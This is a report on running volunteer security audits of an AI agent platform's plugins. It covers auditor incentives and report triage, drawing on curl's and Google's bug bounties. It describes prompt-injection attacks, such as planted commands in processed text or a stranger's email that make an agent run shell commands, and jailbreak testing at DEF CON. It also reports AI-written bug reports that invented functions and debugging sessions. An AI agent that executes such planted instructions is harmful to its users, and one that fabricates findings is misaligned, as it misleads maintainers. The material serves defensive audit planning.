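### Which plugins to review before a release

A team can cover every plugin, but not examine each one closely, by running automated checks for known mistakes and asking volunteers to confirm the results. Li and colleagues reviewed 3,428 flagged cases for their whole study of ClawHub in about two person-months, or roughly 320 hours. That is well within the hypothetical crowd's 1,000 hours, although the reviewers were experts and volunteers might need longer. This approach misses whatever the checks weren't designed to find, including most mistakes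 in a skill's written instructions.

Reviewing only the most installed plugins protects many users per hour of work, but popular plugins can still have flaws. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed 84 of 100 sampled findings in popular skills. On ClawHub, skills with a confirmed flaw were slightly more popular than average, but only 13.6 percent of them were in the top tenth by downloads, so a review limited to that tenth would have missed the rest. The most popular plugins are also the most likely to have had some scrutiny already.

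On a platform where every plugin inherits the agent's powers, a team that selects plugins by dangerous permissions has to work out which powers each one uses. SkillSpector flags 49 percent of ClawHub's skills, so its warnings would barely narrow the choice. A stricter rule could select plugins that both read passwords or keys and communicate over the network. Among 264 skills with confirmed flaws, only 46 percent did both in the same code, so this rule would have missed more than half. It would also miss plugins that seem harmless alone but pass an attacker's text to a more powerful plugin.

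For a release with 2,000 plugins, a reasonable compromise would be to run the automated checks on all of them, then spend most of the volunteers' time on perhaps 200. These should include the most installed plugins and those that take in text from strangers and can also run commands or read secrets. The team could add a few dozen at random to learn about the plugins it would otherwise skip. If a plugin's author doesn't respond to a serious report, the team can hold the plugin back or at least label it as unrepaired.

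Some of the danger is better handled in the platform than in each plugin. Li and colleagues had an agent use 200 of the flagged skills while it processed text containing planted commands. The commands ran in 97 cases, but almost always before the skill had started. The agent had copied the planted text into its own command line, and the command interpreter executed it. When the team changed how the agent started skills so that the interpreter no longer processed the text, the attack worked in only 10 of those 97 cases. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. But a change like this protects users of every plugin, including those that no volunteer has time to check.

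## Recruiting auditors and dividing the work

If volunteer auditors choose freely which plugins and parts of the platform to review, many will go where they expect quick finds. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, surveyed and interviewed auditors who take part in bug bounties. The most important factor in choosing a program was its scope, meaning the systems and types of flaw it covers. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope, which should contain more flaws, and familiar technology, in which they find flaws more easily.

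Auditors can each make a sensible choice and still leave some components unexamined. Suppose a platform has twenty components and each of a hundred auditors picks one. If they pick at random, each component has a 0.6 percent chance of being missed. But if each auditor has an 80 percent chance of picking one of the five most promising components, then on average those five get sixteen auditors each and about four of the other fifteen get none.

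### Using credit to spread people out

In *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, Collet and Korman (2018) analysed a simple version of this problem. Several searchers simultaneously pick one site each, without knowing the others' choices. The group collects a site's value if at least one searcher goes there.

Suppose two auditors choose between a component worth 10 points and one worth 3. If both get full credit for a shared find, both pick the first component. If they split the credit, the first is still worth 5 points to each, so both still pick it. But if auditors who pick the same component get nothing, each will end up trying the second about 23 percent of the time. At least one of them then examines it 41 percent of the time, and the pair covers components worth 10.7 points on average instead of 10. A coordinator who sent one auditor to each component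 would cover all 13.

Collet and Korman proved that rewarding searchers only for sites no one else visits gives the best coverage possible when they all follow the same strategy and can't coordinate. Every other rule of this kind, including those that punish collisions, does worse in some cases. With this rule, *k* searchers cover more than 63 percent of the value that a coordinator would get by sending one to each of the *k* best sites. Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players*, studied a search for a single treasure over several rounds and again found this rule the best of those that treat everyone alike. In many cases the search also stayed efficient when a few searchers dropped out, which matters with volunteers.

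These models assume that a searcher who visits the right site always finds what is there. Real auditors miss things, so a second auditor on the same component may find what the first missed. A volunteer who gets nothing for a correct report may leave, and duplicates were among the five biggest complaints in the survey by Akgul and colleagues. Four interviewees said it helped to be added to the original report, even without payment, because this showed that the program was telling the truth about the duplicate. A volunteer audit could also add duplicate finders to the original report and reserve public credit for sole finders.

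### Four ways to divide the work

Organisers can also tell people where to look. The main options differ roughly as follows:

| Method | Coverage | Duplicates | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Gaps in parts that look dull or difficult | Many | People do what they know and enjoy |
| Assignment by component | Every part gets attention, but from fewer different people | Fewer | Clear responsibility, but some people get parts that don't suit them |
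| Two independent auditors per component | A second chance to catch each flaw, at twice the cost | Some, mostly of easy flaws | Less pressure on each auditor, but also some repeated work |
| Rotation | Several people see each part in turn | Few if auditors can see earlier reports, otherwise many | Variety, but each move means learning a new part |

Assigning auditors to components can reduce duplicate reports without reducing the number of flaws found. Suppose the program with forty easy and ten hard flaws has ten equal components and a hundred auditors. If they all search the whole program evenly, they find about 44 of the 50 flaws and submit 805 correct reports. If each component instead gets ten auditors, who each spend ten times as long on it, they still find about 44 flaws on average but submit only 362 correct reports. The total effort per flaw is the same, but an auditor who finds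 the same flaw several times reports it only once.

This calculation assumes that all the auditors are alike. But only one auditor in forty understands the obscure message format discussed earlier, and a hundred auditors who search the whole program have a 39 percent chance of finding the flaw in it. If the organisers assign ten people to each component at random, the chance drops to 20 percent, because the component may not get anyone who knows the format. If they instead use a short questionnaire to find everyone who understands the format and assign them all to that component, the chance rises to about 90 percent, so the questionnaire could help more than doubling the number of auditors.

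Assigning two auditors to the same component, without letting them see each other's notes, reduces the chance of missing a flaw. If each has a 60 percent chance of finding it, together they have an 84 percent chance. The overlap between their finds also helps the team estimate how many flaws both missed. But a team with twenty auditors and twenty equal components can cover only ten components this way. On average, it would find 42 percent of such flaws across all twenty, compared with 60 percent if it assigned one auditor to each. Double coverage therefore makes the most sense for components where a missed flaw would do the most damage.

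Rotation brings in people with different knowledge, but an auditor who needs a day to understand each component and moves every two days spends half the time learning. Volunteers have tried a form of rotation before. Computer scientist Crispin Cowan launched Sardonix in 2002, with initial funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, to track who had audited which open-source code. One auditor would check a software package file by file, and the next would repeat the process, according to SecurityFocus' *Why Sardonix Failed*. LinuxSecurity's *DARPA-funded Linux security hub withers* describes a public ranking in which auditors would rise for code examined and flaws found, and lose points if a later auditor found something they had missed. The penalty should have discouraged careless reading, but it also gave people a reason to avoid difficult code.

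Two years after Sardonix launched, Poulsen (2004) reported that it was about to be abandoned. Sardonix was a response to the failure of the Linux Security Audit Project, founded in 1998. Cowan (2002) wrote in *Sardonix Security Auditing Portal* that the earlier project had become a chat room whose members no longer audited much software. Robertson (2002) suggested in a mailing-list reply that it might have failed because it didn't teach newcomers how to audit code.

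### Searching broadly or deeply

*The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested a way to make better use of inexperienced auditors. It compared two strategies for choosing targets. In a depth-first search, a team picks a few important programs and keeps working on them. In a breadth-first search, the team collects a large pool of programs and does just enough work on each to start an automated search.

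The automated search was mainly fuzzing, which needs a harness, code that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the program under test. In the breadth-first process, a novice picks a program, reads about it, gets it running and tries to build a harness. If this succeeds, the novice starts the fuzzer and works on another program until the results are ready. If building the harness would take too long, the novice writes down what they have learned and queues the program for more experienced people, who can modify it to get around obstacles such as encryption. The top experts, who can build new tools, receive only programs that are exceptionally important or that everyone else has failed to handle.

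The researchers summed up the choice of target in a formula, P = (L × V) − (T × S), where P is the expected profit, L is the likelihood of success, V is the value of success, and T and S are the time and skill required. A novice should therefore abandon a program once it becomes clear that it will take a lot of time or skill.

Twelve people from US Cyber Command took part in November 2019. The researchers divided them into two teams of six with similar experience and taught everyone to use a popular fuzzer. Each team spent four days on one strategy, depth-first or breadth-first, and then four on the other. They searched a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, so that the researchers could compare what they found with later fixes. The depth-first targets were a remote-login server and a web server, both open to network connections by default. For the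 breadth-first search, the teams could choose from about 1,000 other packages, and their leaders encouraged them to pick ones they could handle in two hours.

Afterwards, the researchers ran every harness three times for 24 hours, and a tool sorted the resulting crashes into distinct bugs:

| Team and strategy | Week | Harnesses | Bugs found in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 1 | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
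| Team B, breadth-first | 1 | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team A, breadth-first | 2 | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first | 2 | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

The breadth-first searches produced 103 harnesses, compared with 20 for the depth-first searches, and each harness found about twice as many bugs. The difference in bugs was statistically significant when the researchers combined both teams' results (p = 0.002), but none of the three separate comparisons met their strict threshold of 0.02. Only the breadth-first searches found bugs that made a program write outside its allotted memory, a particularly dangerous type.

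The participants reported less frustration and doubt during breadth-first work. All of them thought it was easier to start with and easier for a novice to contribute to, but it left them feeling less part of a team. Skill tests showed no statistically significant improvement over the two weeks, though the result for all twelve people only just missed the threshold.

In the depth-first searches, novices soon ran out of useful things to do. Others spent so long on one complicated component that they neglected the rest. Team members also had to spend time keeping one another informed to avoid duplicate work.

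The comparison favoured the breadth-first strategy because a thousand packages contain more bugs than two, and those two were harder than average to analyse. Nosco and colleagues conceded this but argued that it was the point, because committing to one target is not the easiest way to find bugs. Their argument works well for someone who wants to find bugs anywhere, but a team about to release an agent platform can't swap its login code for an easier program. The experiment was also small, its team leaders were researchers who preferred the breadth-first strategy, and nobody rated how serious the bugs were.

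The breadth-first searches found mostly easy flaws because participants looked for programs where they could set up a search within hours, then left the rest to a fuzzer. The process is meant to save experts' time for harder targets, but the researchers didn't report how many bugs the experts found in programs that novices had passed on. Breadth-first work therefore seems well suited to a large collection of plugins, while the platform's most sensitive components still need experts who stay with them. The team should also put the most important plugins at the top of the list, because participants tended to work through their unsorted list from top to bottom.

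### A crowd at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger crowd testing a single system at the second Generative Red Team challenge, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and answers. The event shows what it takes to organise a crowd of testers. But the participants tested how the models behaved, not the code of the tool around them, so the results can't show how many vulnerabilities a crowd would find in an agent platform.

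Participants had to find behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation. The judges used a rubric with three criteria: significance (whether the problem is important), evidence (whether the data supports the claim) and consistency (whether the behaviour violates the documentation). Participants submitted 200 reports, or two for every five people, and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

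Each report was a small scientific argument, so the judges started with quick checks and read closely only the reports that passed. They sent most reports back after the quick checks, most often because the author had shown one example of a known type of failure instead of a pattern.

To keep people interested, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants then produced many jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer, frustrated by early rejections, earned some of the small awards, then learned to demonstrate systematic failures and ended up with $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe this person would have given up without the small awards and the later, stricter rule.

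The winner of the prize for best single report described the event in a post for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They also began with a jailbreak, found the second day's rules confusing and had to ask an organiser what counted as a flaw. The winning report showed that the model would readily summarise laws that didn't exist. The judges first asked for twenty examples instead of eight, which took patience because the model responded slowly. The organisers then added a warning to the documentation that the model was not a substitute for professional advice.

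The organisers planned the event in three months and joined four pieces of software to run it. Most of the accepted reports came through a simple web page rather than a more powerful tool for automated tests. Participants had no built-in way to label answers as safe or unsafe and no public list of accepted reports to learn from, so the staff ended up running a help desk. The complete log of prompts and answers worked well because it prevented participants from showing only the failures.

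While reading the reports, the judges also discovered that the filter was set more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted the main model to refuse instead of blocking the answer directly. Many reports reflected this setting, so part of the crowd's effort went into a configuration that the developers hadn't meant to test.

### What organisers have to provide

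Organisers of a platform audit should therefore check the settings before they freeze the build, and then give everyone the same copy. Auditors also need a test setup that works immediately. In a pilot for their experiment, Nosco's team lost hours because some harnesses didn't work after they were moved to another network, so the team then required each auditor to package a harness with everything needed to run it. For an agent platform, the setup should include sample plugins, fake passwords and simulated mail and chat services, because the platform's developers can't give permission to attack another company's servers.

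The threat description should state who the attacker is, what access they already have and what they must not be able to do. Unclear scope was the third-biggest complaint in the survey by Akgul and colleagues. Two of their interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw, to avoid an argument about scope.

Legal permission is usually a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against auditors who follow the rules. Sixteen of the 24 people interviewed thought bug bounties without a safe harbour were risky, and six wouldn't consider taking part in them.

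Many AI companies don't provide these basics even for products already in use. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 of them and found that 96 had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their policies. Of the policies that did so, 67 percent contained a safe harbour, compared with 18 percent of the others. The 48 companies also disagreed about what they would accept:

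| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

The companies agreed most about familiar security violations and least about how a model behaves. Prompt injection is an awkward category because the term refers to a method of attack, and the result may be an odd answer or a stolen password. An audit can avoid much of this confusion by defining its scope by results. For example, it could accept any attack in which a stranger's email makes the agent run a command, whatever the method.

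A policy may also omit problems that the company would fix. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but Cursor's developers had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. An auditor who read only the policy couldn't have known that such a report would be welcome.

If a product relies on another company's model, auditors may also not know who should get a report. Piao and colleagues recommend that the product's developer either forward reports or tell auditors which models it uses and where to send reports about them. In an agent platform, the responsible party could also be a plugin's author. Organisers should therefore name an owner for each part of the system and offer one private channel that passes each report to the right person. The owner also has to reply, since slow or missing responses were the biggest complaint in the survey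 by Akgul's team.

### Why auditors come and who stays

Akgul and colleagues also asked 159 auditors to rate the benefits of bug bounties and turned the ratings into scores. In their model, the chance that an auditor prefers one benefit to another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores. Money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and reputation 0.048. An auditor would prefer money to reputation about 80 percent of the time, but money to learning only 53 percent.

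These people had already chosen to work for bounties, so they probably care more about money than volunteers do. Reputation may also matter more on a famous project. Peter Steinberger thought auditors came to OpenClaw, which paid nothing, for the credit. Some wanted a role in the project itself. One of OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub he had turned to security because Steinberger was ignoring him. But Sardonix offered a public ranking and still failed, so credit alone may not be enough for a project that attracts less attention.

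Learning is probably the most promising motive for a volunteer audit, because organisers can offer it easily. Eighteen of the 24 people interviewed learned from published reports of other people's finds. During a pre-release audit, organisers could share confirmed reports privately with all the auditors, which would also reduce duplicates. But auditors who read them may start looking for the same kinds of flaw, which would make the pairs less independent.

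Other people find flaws just by using the product. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) suggests that these "incidental" auditors make up most participants in Google's bounty program and hardly respond to higher rewards. "Professional" auditors treat the search as a major source of income. The researchers had no data on people's motives, but the distinction fits what happened after Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024.

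In the next six months, the program received three more flaws of this kind per month. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 per month. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive, and earlier participants also found more flaws in the most important systems. Google programs with unchanged rewards showed no significant increase. Wang and colleagues caution that other events could have contributed. They suggest that auditors may already have been finding nearly as many of the easy flaws as they could, and that higher rewards made the harder ones worth looking for.

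Without such rewards, people have good reason to leave once they have found the easy flaws. In the HackerOne data that Maillart and colleagues studied, later finds paid more, but not enough to offset how rarely people reached them. Within a single program, the expected payoff from a person's tenth find was only about 35 percent of that from the first. Across all programs, the expected payoff from the tenth find was about 55 percent higher than from the first, so auditors did better by moving between programs. The researchers therefore advised companies to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who had already done well.

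None of these studies followed unpaid auditors until they stopped searching, so it is unclear how many volunteers would keep looking for the hard flaws. A team could plan for departures by inviting some volunteers to start in the second week, when they can read the first group's reports and begin with the parts that others gave up on. If the team has a little money, the bounty evidence suggests paying a few experts to search those parts rather than paying everyone a small amount.

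## Sorting reports: validity, duplicates and severity

Every report a volunteer sends adds to the reviewers' triage work. If they fall behind, valid reports sit unread as the release date approaches, and the flaws they describe are as dangerous to users as if nobody had found them.

### One report, from arrival to retest

Suppose a volunteer reports that a stranger's email can make an agent run a command through a calendar plugin. The reviewer first needs enough information to check the claim. Some of the best public advice on this comes from curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations. curl isn't an AI tool, and outsiders mostly audit it after release, but its small security team has described its methods in unusual detail. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asks auditors to open with a short paragraph in their own words that explains the problem and the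 harm it can do. Auditors who can't do this don't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. They should also give the affected versions, a reproducer (a script or small program that triggers the flaw) and, if possible, a patch.

A report about an agent platform also needs details such as the installed plugins, the settings, the language model, and the access the attacker starts with. The auditor should include the number of attempts, because claiming that a planted instruction worked once in twenty tries is different from claiming that it worked every time.

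The reviewer then runs the reproducer on a clean copy of the frozen build. If the command runs, the claim is true, but it may not describe a vulnerability. In May 2026, curl's team received an analysis made with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the team accepted one. Three others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

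An agent's trust model needs to cover text from strangers. In its bug bounty, GitHub generally rejects reports in which a user gives malicious text to an AI tool and gets a bad result, because the user chose to trust that text. In the calendar example, the user made no such choice, since the email arrived and the agent read it. The team has to decide whether connecting an agent to an inbox means trusting everyone who can send email to it. If the trust model leaves this open, reviewers will have to decide during the audit, and may decide differently each time.

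Even experienced reviewers find some cases hard to classify. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then changed the verdict to "just a bug". Another report showed that curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the address began with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attack would have required several unlikely conditions. The team fixed the mistake in December 2025 but refused to assign a CVE identifier. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and agreed with the team in June 2026. A team with a release date can also fix a flaw before settling how to classify it.

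Next, the reviewer looks for reports with the same root cause. Suppose other volunteers have reported that email can trigger commands through a travel plugin and a notes plugin. If all three plugins pass text to the same faulty function in the platform, one repair will stop all three attacks, so the reports describe one flaw. If each plugin's author made a separate mistake, there are three flaws, each with a different owner. The reviewer may therefore have to work out the repair before knowing how many flaws there are.

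curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses four severity levels, from low to critical, and avoids numerical scores because the team thinks they are often wrong. One of curl's worst recent flaws could let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading data to it. The team rated it high rather than critical because an attacker would need an upload of roughly the right size, knowledge of the victim's processor type and a particular sequence of memory operations. Most attempts would probably just crash the program.

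The reviewer then assigns the flaw to whoever can repair it, which in the example is either the platform's developers or the plugin's author. Someone who didn't write the repair should rerun the reproducer and try variations. If an email can no longer trigger the command but a calendar invitation still can, the repair is incomplete. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that as soon as curl's team announces a repair, many auditors use AI models to look for gaps in it and for similar mistakes nearby.

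### When the backlog grows

A backlog grows whenever

reports per day × hours per report > reviewer hours per day

Suppose an audit receives 40 reports a day, and each takes an hour and a half to review. Five reviewers who each spend six hours a day on triage can review 20 of them, so the other 20 wait. After ten working days, the team has a backlog of 200 reports, which would take another ten days to clear. If it releases the tool on the tenth day, it won't know what half of the reports it received contain.

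The order in which the team reviews reports then determines which flaws it learns about. Auditors usually find the easy flaws first, so a team that reads reports in order of arrival will spend much of its time on those. Reports from the last few days include many duplicates, but they are more likely to describe hard flaws that took someone a week to work out.

A quick first look at every report can help. At five minutes each, 400 reports take 33 hours, which leaves the five reviewers 267 hours, enough to fully review about 178 reports. If the first look lets them close half of the 400 as obvious duplicates or mistakes, only about 22 reports will still need a full review on the tenth day, and the team can make sure these are the least worrying ones. However, reviewers will sometimes close a report after five minutes when it needed an hour's review.

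The severity an auditor claims is some help in deciding which reports to review first. Stenberg wrote that reporters to curl almost never understate a problem, so a report that its author calls minor can probably wait. Claims of critical severity are much less informative. OpenClaw's maintainers, for instance, closed most such reports as invalid.

Before curl ended its bug bounty, each report occupied three or four reviewers, and checking took between 30 minutes and three hours on average, according to Xakep's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026). If each reviewer spent that long, a single report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. At one report a day, the seven-person security team would spend 10.5 to 84 hours a week on checking.

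In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each issue takes hours to days of work and noted that higher-quality reports take longer. A reviewer may be able to dismiss nonsense in minutes, but a plausible claim about an unusual combination of settings needs careful study. The repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

The same talk quoted an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, or most of a year for one person, and cost about $128,000, some 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security sells security products, and a sensible team would sort the findings before reading them all, but the example shows why an audit can still be expensive when the search is cheap.

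Reviewers also have other work to do as a release approaches. A few days before the September 2026 release, curl's team stopped assessing reports to prepare the new version properly. Stenberg wrote afterwards that the team was returning to a long queue and already knew that some of the reports in it were valid. A volunteer audit should therefore stop accepting ordinary reports some days before the team decides whether to ship, and keep a separate route for emergencies.

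That route can work well if someone recognises a serious report quickly. The report about malicious servers reached curl on 15 September, and the team confirmed it within hours. It then shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. The new version, released on 14 October, fixed that flaw and 21 less serious ones.

### From bad reports to too many good ones

curl's bug bounty, which covered software already in use, started in April 2019 and ended in January 2026. Over that time it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In the earlier years, Stenberg reported, more than 15 percent of submissions turned out to be vulnerabilities. In 2025, the share fell below 5 percent.

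Much of the decline came from people submitting text that AI models had made up. One report, which Stenberg later showed to audiences, described a function that didn't exist and included a record of a debugging session that never happened. Quality fell even among reports that weren't obviously machine-written, perhaps because AI had also misled the people who wrote them. Stenberg wondered, too, whether auditors had already found the easy flaws in the first five years.

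In January 2026, the team received seven reports within 16 hours, none of which described a real vulnerability. At the end of the month, the project stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to invent them, and moved its intake from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting system. Fewer reports came in, but the team disliked the new system, partly because they couldn't publish invalid reports, label them for statistics or discuss them without the reporter seeing. On 1 March, the project returned to HackerOne but still paid no rewards.

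The number of reports then rose again, but this time most of them were good. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven new reports in a week, one of which the team confirmed. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of that spring, gives a confirmation rate of about 15 to 16 percent, roughly the same as before 2025. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice as many as in 2025 and four to five times as many as in 2024, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Nearly all the auditors were using AI.

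The curl project ended its bounty and changed its intake system within a few weeks, while AI tools were also getting better, so it is hard to tell how much ending the bounty improved the reports. Elektroniktidningen reported that Stenberg thinks the tools were the main reason, because HackerOne had changed almost nothing and maintainers of many other projects noticed the same shift. The bounty also can't fully explain the earlier increase in reports, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, while curl's reports were increasing sharply.

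By mid-November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since the start of the year, almost as many as in nearly seven years of the bounty. The low validity rate in 2025 therefore did not mean that curl had few flaws left. If auditors had already found the easy ones, those were only the flaws that were easy to find with the tools of that time. New tools made other flaws easy to find, and a count of the easy flaws left in an agent platform can go out of date just as quickly.

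The new reports exhausted the maintainers, so curl accepted none in July. They expected a flood of reports when they reopened on 3 August, but Stenberg counted only seven in the first week, again with one confirmed. Auditors may have gone to other projects, or may search only when they can submit what they find. But by early September the queue was long again.

In October, the project asked auditors to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. More than 90 percent of submissions over the previous few years had been below high severity. Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help to assess the reports and check the fixes. Attackers can also read the reports and have slightly longer to exploit the flaws, a drawback the team accepted. Secrecy already offered less protection, because several people would sometimes report the same flaw within days of one another.

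A team auditing a release candidate risks less by working in public, unless the same flaw exists in the version that people already use.

Google fared worse with its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the program stopped accepting vulnerability reports for these products on 1 October. Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the vast majority were invalid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

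Google and curl had opposite complaints in the same autumn, although both were dealing with open-source software already in use. Google paid for reports and curl no longer did, so people who send careless reports may have gone where they could be paid. But the projects differ in many other ways, and two programs are too few to show whether payment explains the difference.

### What counts as an invalid report

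"Invalid" can mean several different things. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source programs with AI, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes how the team submitted them gradually over several days and then judged each one:

| Verdict | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
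| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The validity rate was 11 percent, lower than curl's average for the year, but 41 of the 45 findings (91 percent) pointed to a real problem in the code. Following the one completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code with a version that had the vulnerability the finding described.

A low validity rate can come from auditors who invent problems or from auditors who find real bugs and exaggerate them. Earlier in 2026, about 43 percent of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs. Auditors who invent problems need to test their claims before sending them, while those who exaggerate need a clearer description of what counts as a vulnerability.

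The team had also become stricter, dismissing more of the far-fetched problems that it would once have rated as low severity. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, so curl's validity rates from different years aren't fully comparable. Organisers of a two-week audit can avoid this problem by keeping the same rules throughout.

The curl team decided not to dismiss all minor flaws, although doing so would save more time. If a project refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE identifier, the reporter can appeal and another organisation may assign one. A team preparing a release has more freedom because it can list minor flaws for the next version without first classifying each one.

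### Filters and the auditors they turn away

When a team receives more reports than it has time to review, it can add reviewers or make reports harder to submit. Making them harder to submit usually discourages some good reports as well as bad ones.

In the audit with 400 reports, the team has time to review 200. If 40 of the 400 are valid, reviewing a random half should find about 20 of them. A filter that stops 80 percent of the invalid reports and 20 percent of the valid ones would leave 72 invalid and 32 valid reports, and the team could review all 104. It would lose eight valid reports to the filter but still find about 12 more than by reviewing a random half.

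A filter helps when it lets through a larger share of the valid reports than the team could have read without it, as long as the team can review everything that gets through. In this example, the filter lets through 80 percent, and the team could have read 50 percent. If the team had enough reviewers to read all 400 reports, the same filter would reduce the number of valid reports the team finds from 40 to 32.

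These totals don't show which flaws are lost to the filter. If ten people report the same easy flaw and each report has a 20 percent chance of being rejected, at least one will almost certainly get through, but a hard flaw that only one person found has a 20 percent chance of being lost. A backlog has a similar effect, because it rarely contains every report of an easy flaw but may well contain the only report of a hard one.

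Asking for proof is probably the least harmful filter. GitHub requires a working demonstration of what an attacker can achieve and considers a report incomplete if it only describes what could happen. Stenberg notes that building a reproducer used to be a complicated part of an auditor's work but now often takes only a prompt or two.

Proof doesn't solve every problem, though. All the OSS Scanner findings came with reproducers, but most still described ordinary bugs. A demonstration shows that something happens, but a person usually has to judge whether the trust model forbids it. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google demanded stronger proof for some types of project in March 2026. Google still paused product reports about six months later. Either the rule covered too few projects or checking the supposed proof was too much work.

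A second approach uses an auditor's record. According to GitHub (2026), since July 2026 people without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit only a limited number of reports, up to four at first. GitHub also created an invitation-only program with faster answers and higher pay. A high-severity flaw earns $20,000 there, compared with $5,000 in the public program. To qualify, an auditor needs one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings.

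GitHub presents its public program as a way for newcomers to get into the private one. An invitation-only program would exclude a large group. Stenberg writes that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported anything to it. They include beginners who waste the team's time and specialists who know an obscure part of the code. If only one volunteer in forty understands a certain message format, a rule against reporters without a track record may exclude that person. Limiting newcomers to a few reports each is gentler, because it lets them in but makes them choose their best finds. However, HackerOne's reputation system wasn't enough to protect curl, and a limit doesn't stop many newcomers from submitting one bad report each.

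Some people have suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would also deter people with real finds. In a volunteer audit, even a refundable deposit would lead people to report mainly what they are sure of, unless the team returned deposits for honest mistakes. With a $20 deposit, an auditor who is 90 percent sure of a flaw expects to lose $2, while one who has noticed something odd in unfamiliar code and is only 30 percent sure expects to lose $14, even though the second may have found the harder flaw.

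### Paying someone to check first

A team can also leave submission open and pay reviewers to check auditors' reports before they reach the maintainers. OpenAI set up Patch the Planet, the program that later examined OpenClaw, partly for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from Trail of Bits reproduced each finding, checked it against the project's documentation and threat model, removed duplicates and reconsidered its severity before a maintainer saw it. They also wrote patches. The search relied on AI, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models produce many false alarms.

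Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the program's first week, engineers discovered hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects, filed 51 issues and submitted 64 patches, with many more findings still private. The program turned nobody away, and maintainers received fixes along with bug reports. But it required a security firm's entire research staff, which few volunteer audits could get.

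Paid reviewers also can't make every decision for the maintainers. One of the engineers spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues of varying severity. About a week later, Stenberg wrote that curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The other 21 may have been useful bug reports, and the engineer may never have presented them all as vulnerabilities. But the maintainers still had to read each one, because they know best what the software is supposed to do.

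Repairs can become the next bottleneck. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards for years, paused its payouts in 2026. HackerOne explained that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between the number of findings and open-source projects' capacity to repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. A volunteer audit could also recruit skilled programmers with little experience in finding flaws to reproduce reports, write test cases and draft patches.

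For a team with little money, the cheapest combination is probably to require a reproducer, let each newcomer have only a few reports awaiting review at a time, and pay one or two reviewers to do the initial check. Because the limit covers only reports awaiting review, a newcomer whose first report proves correct can immediately send another. Auditors who can't yet reproduce what they found could ask for help in a separate channel, where other volunteers can work on it without using the reviewers' time.

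### Publishing the whole count

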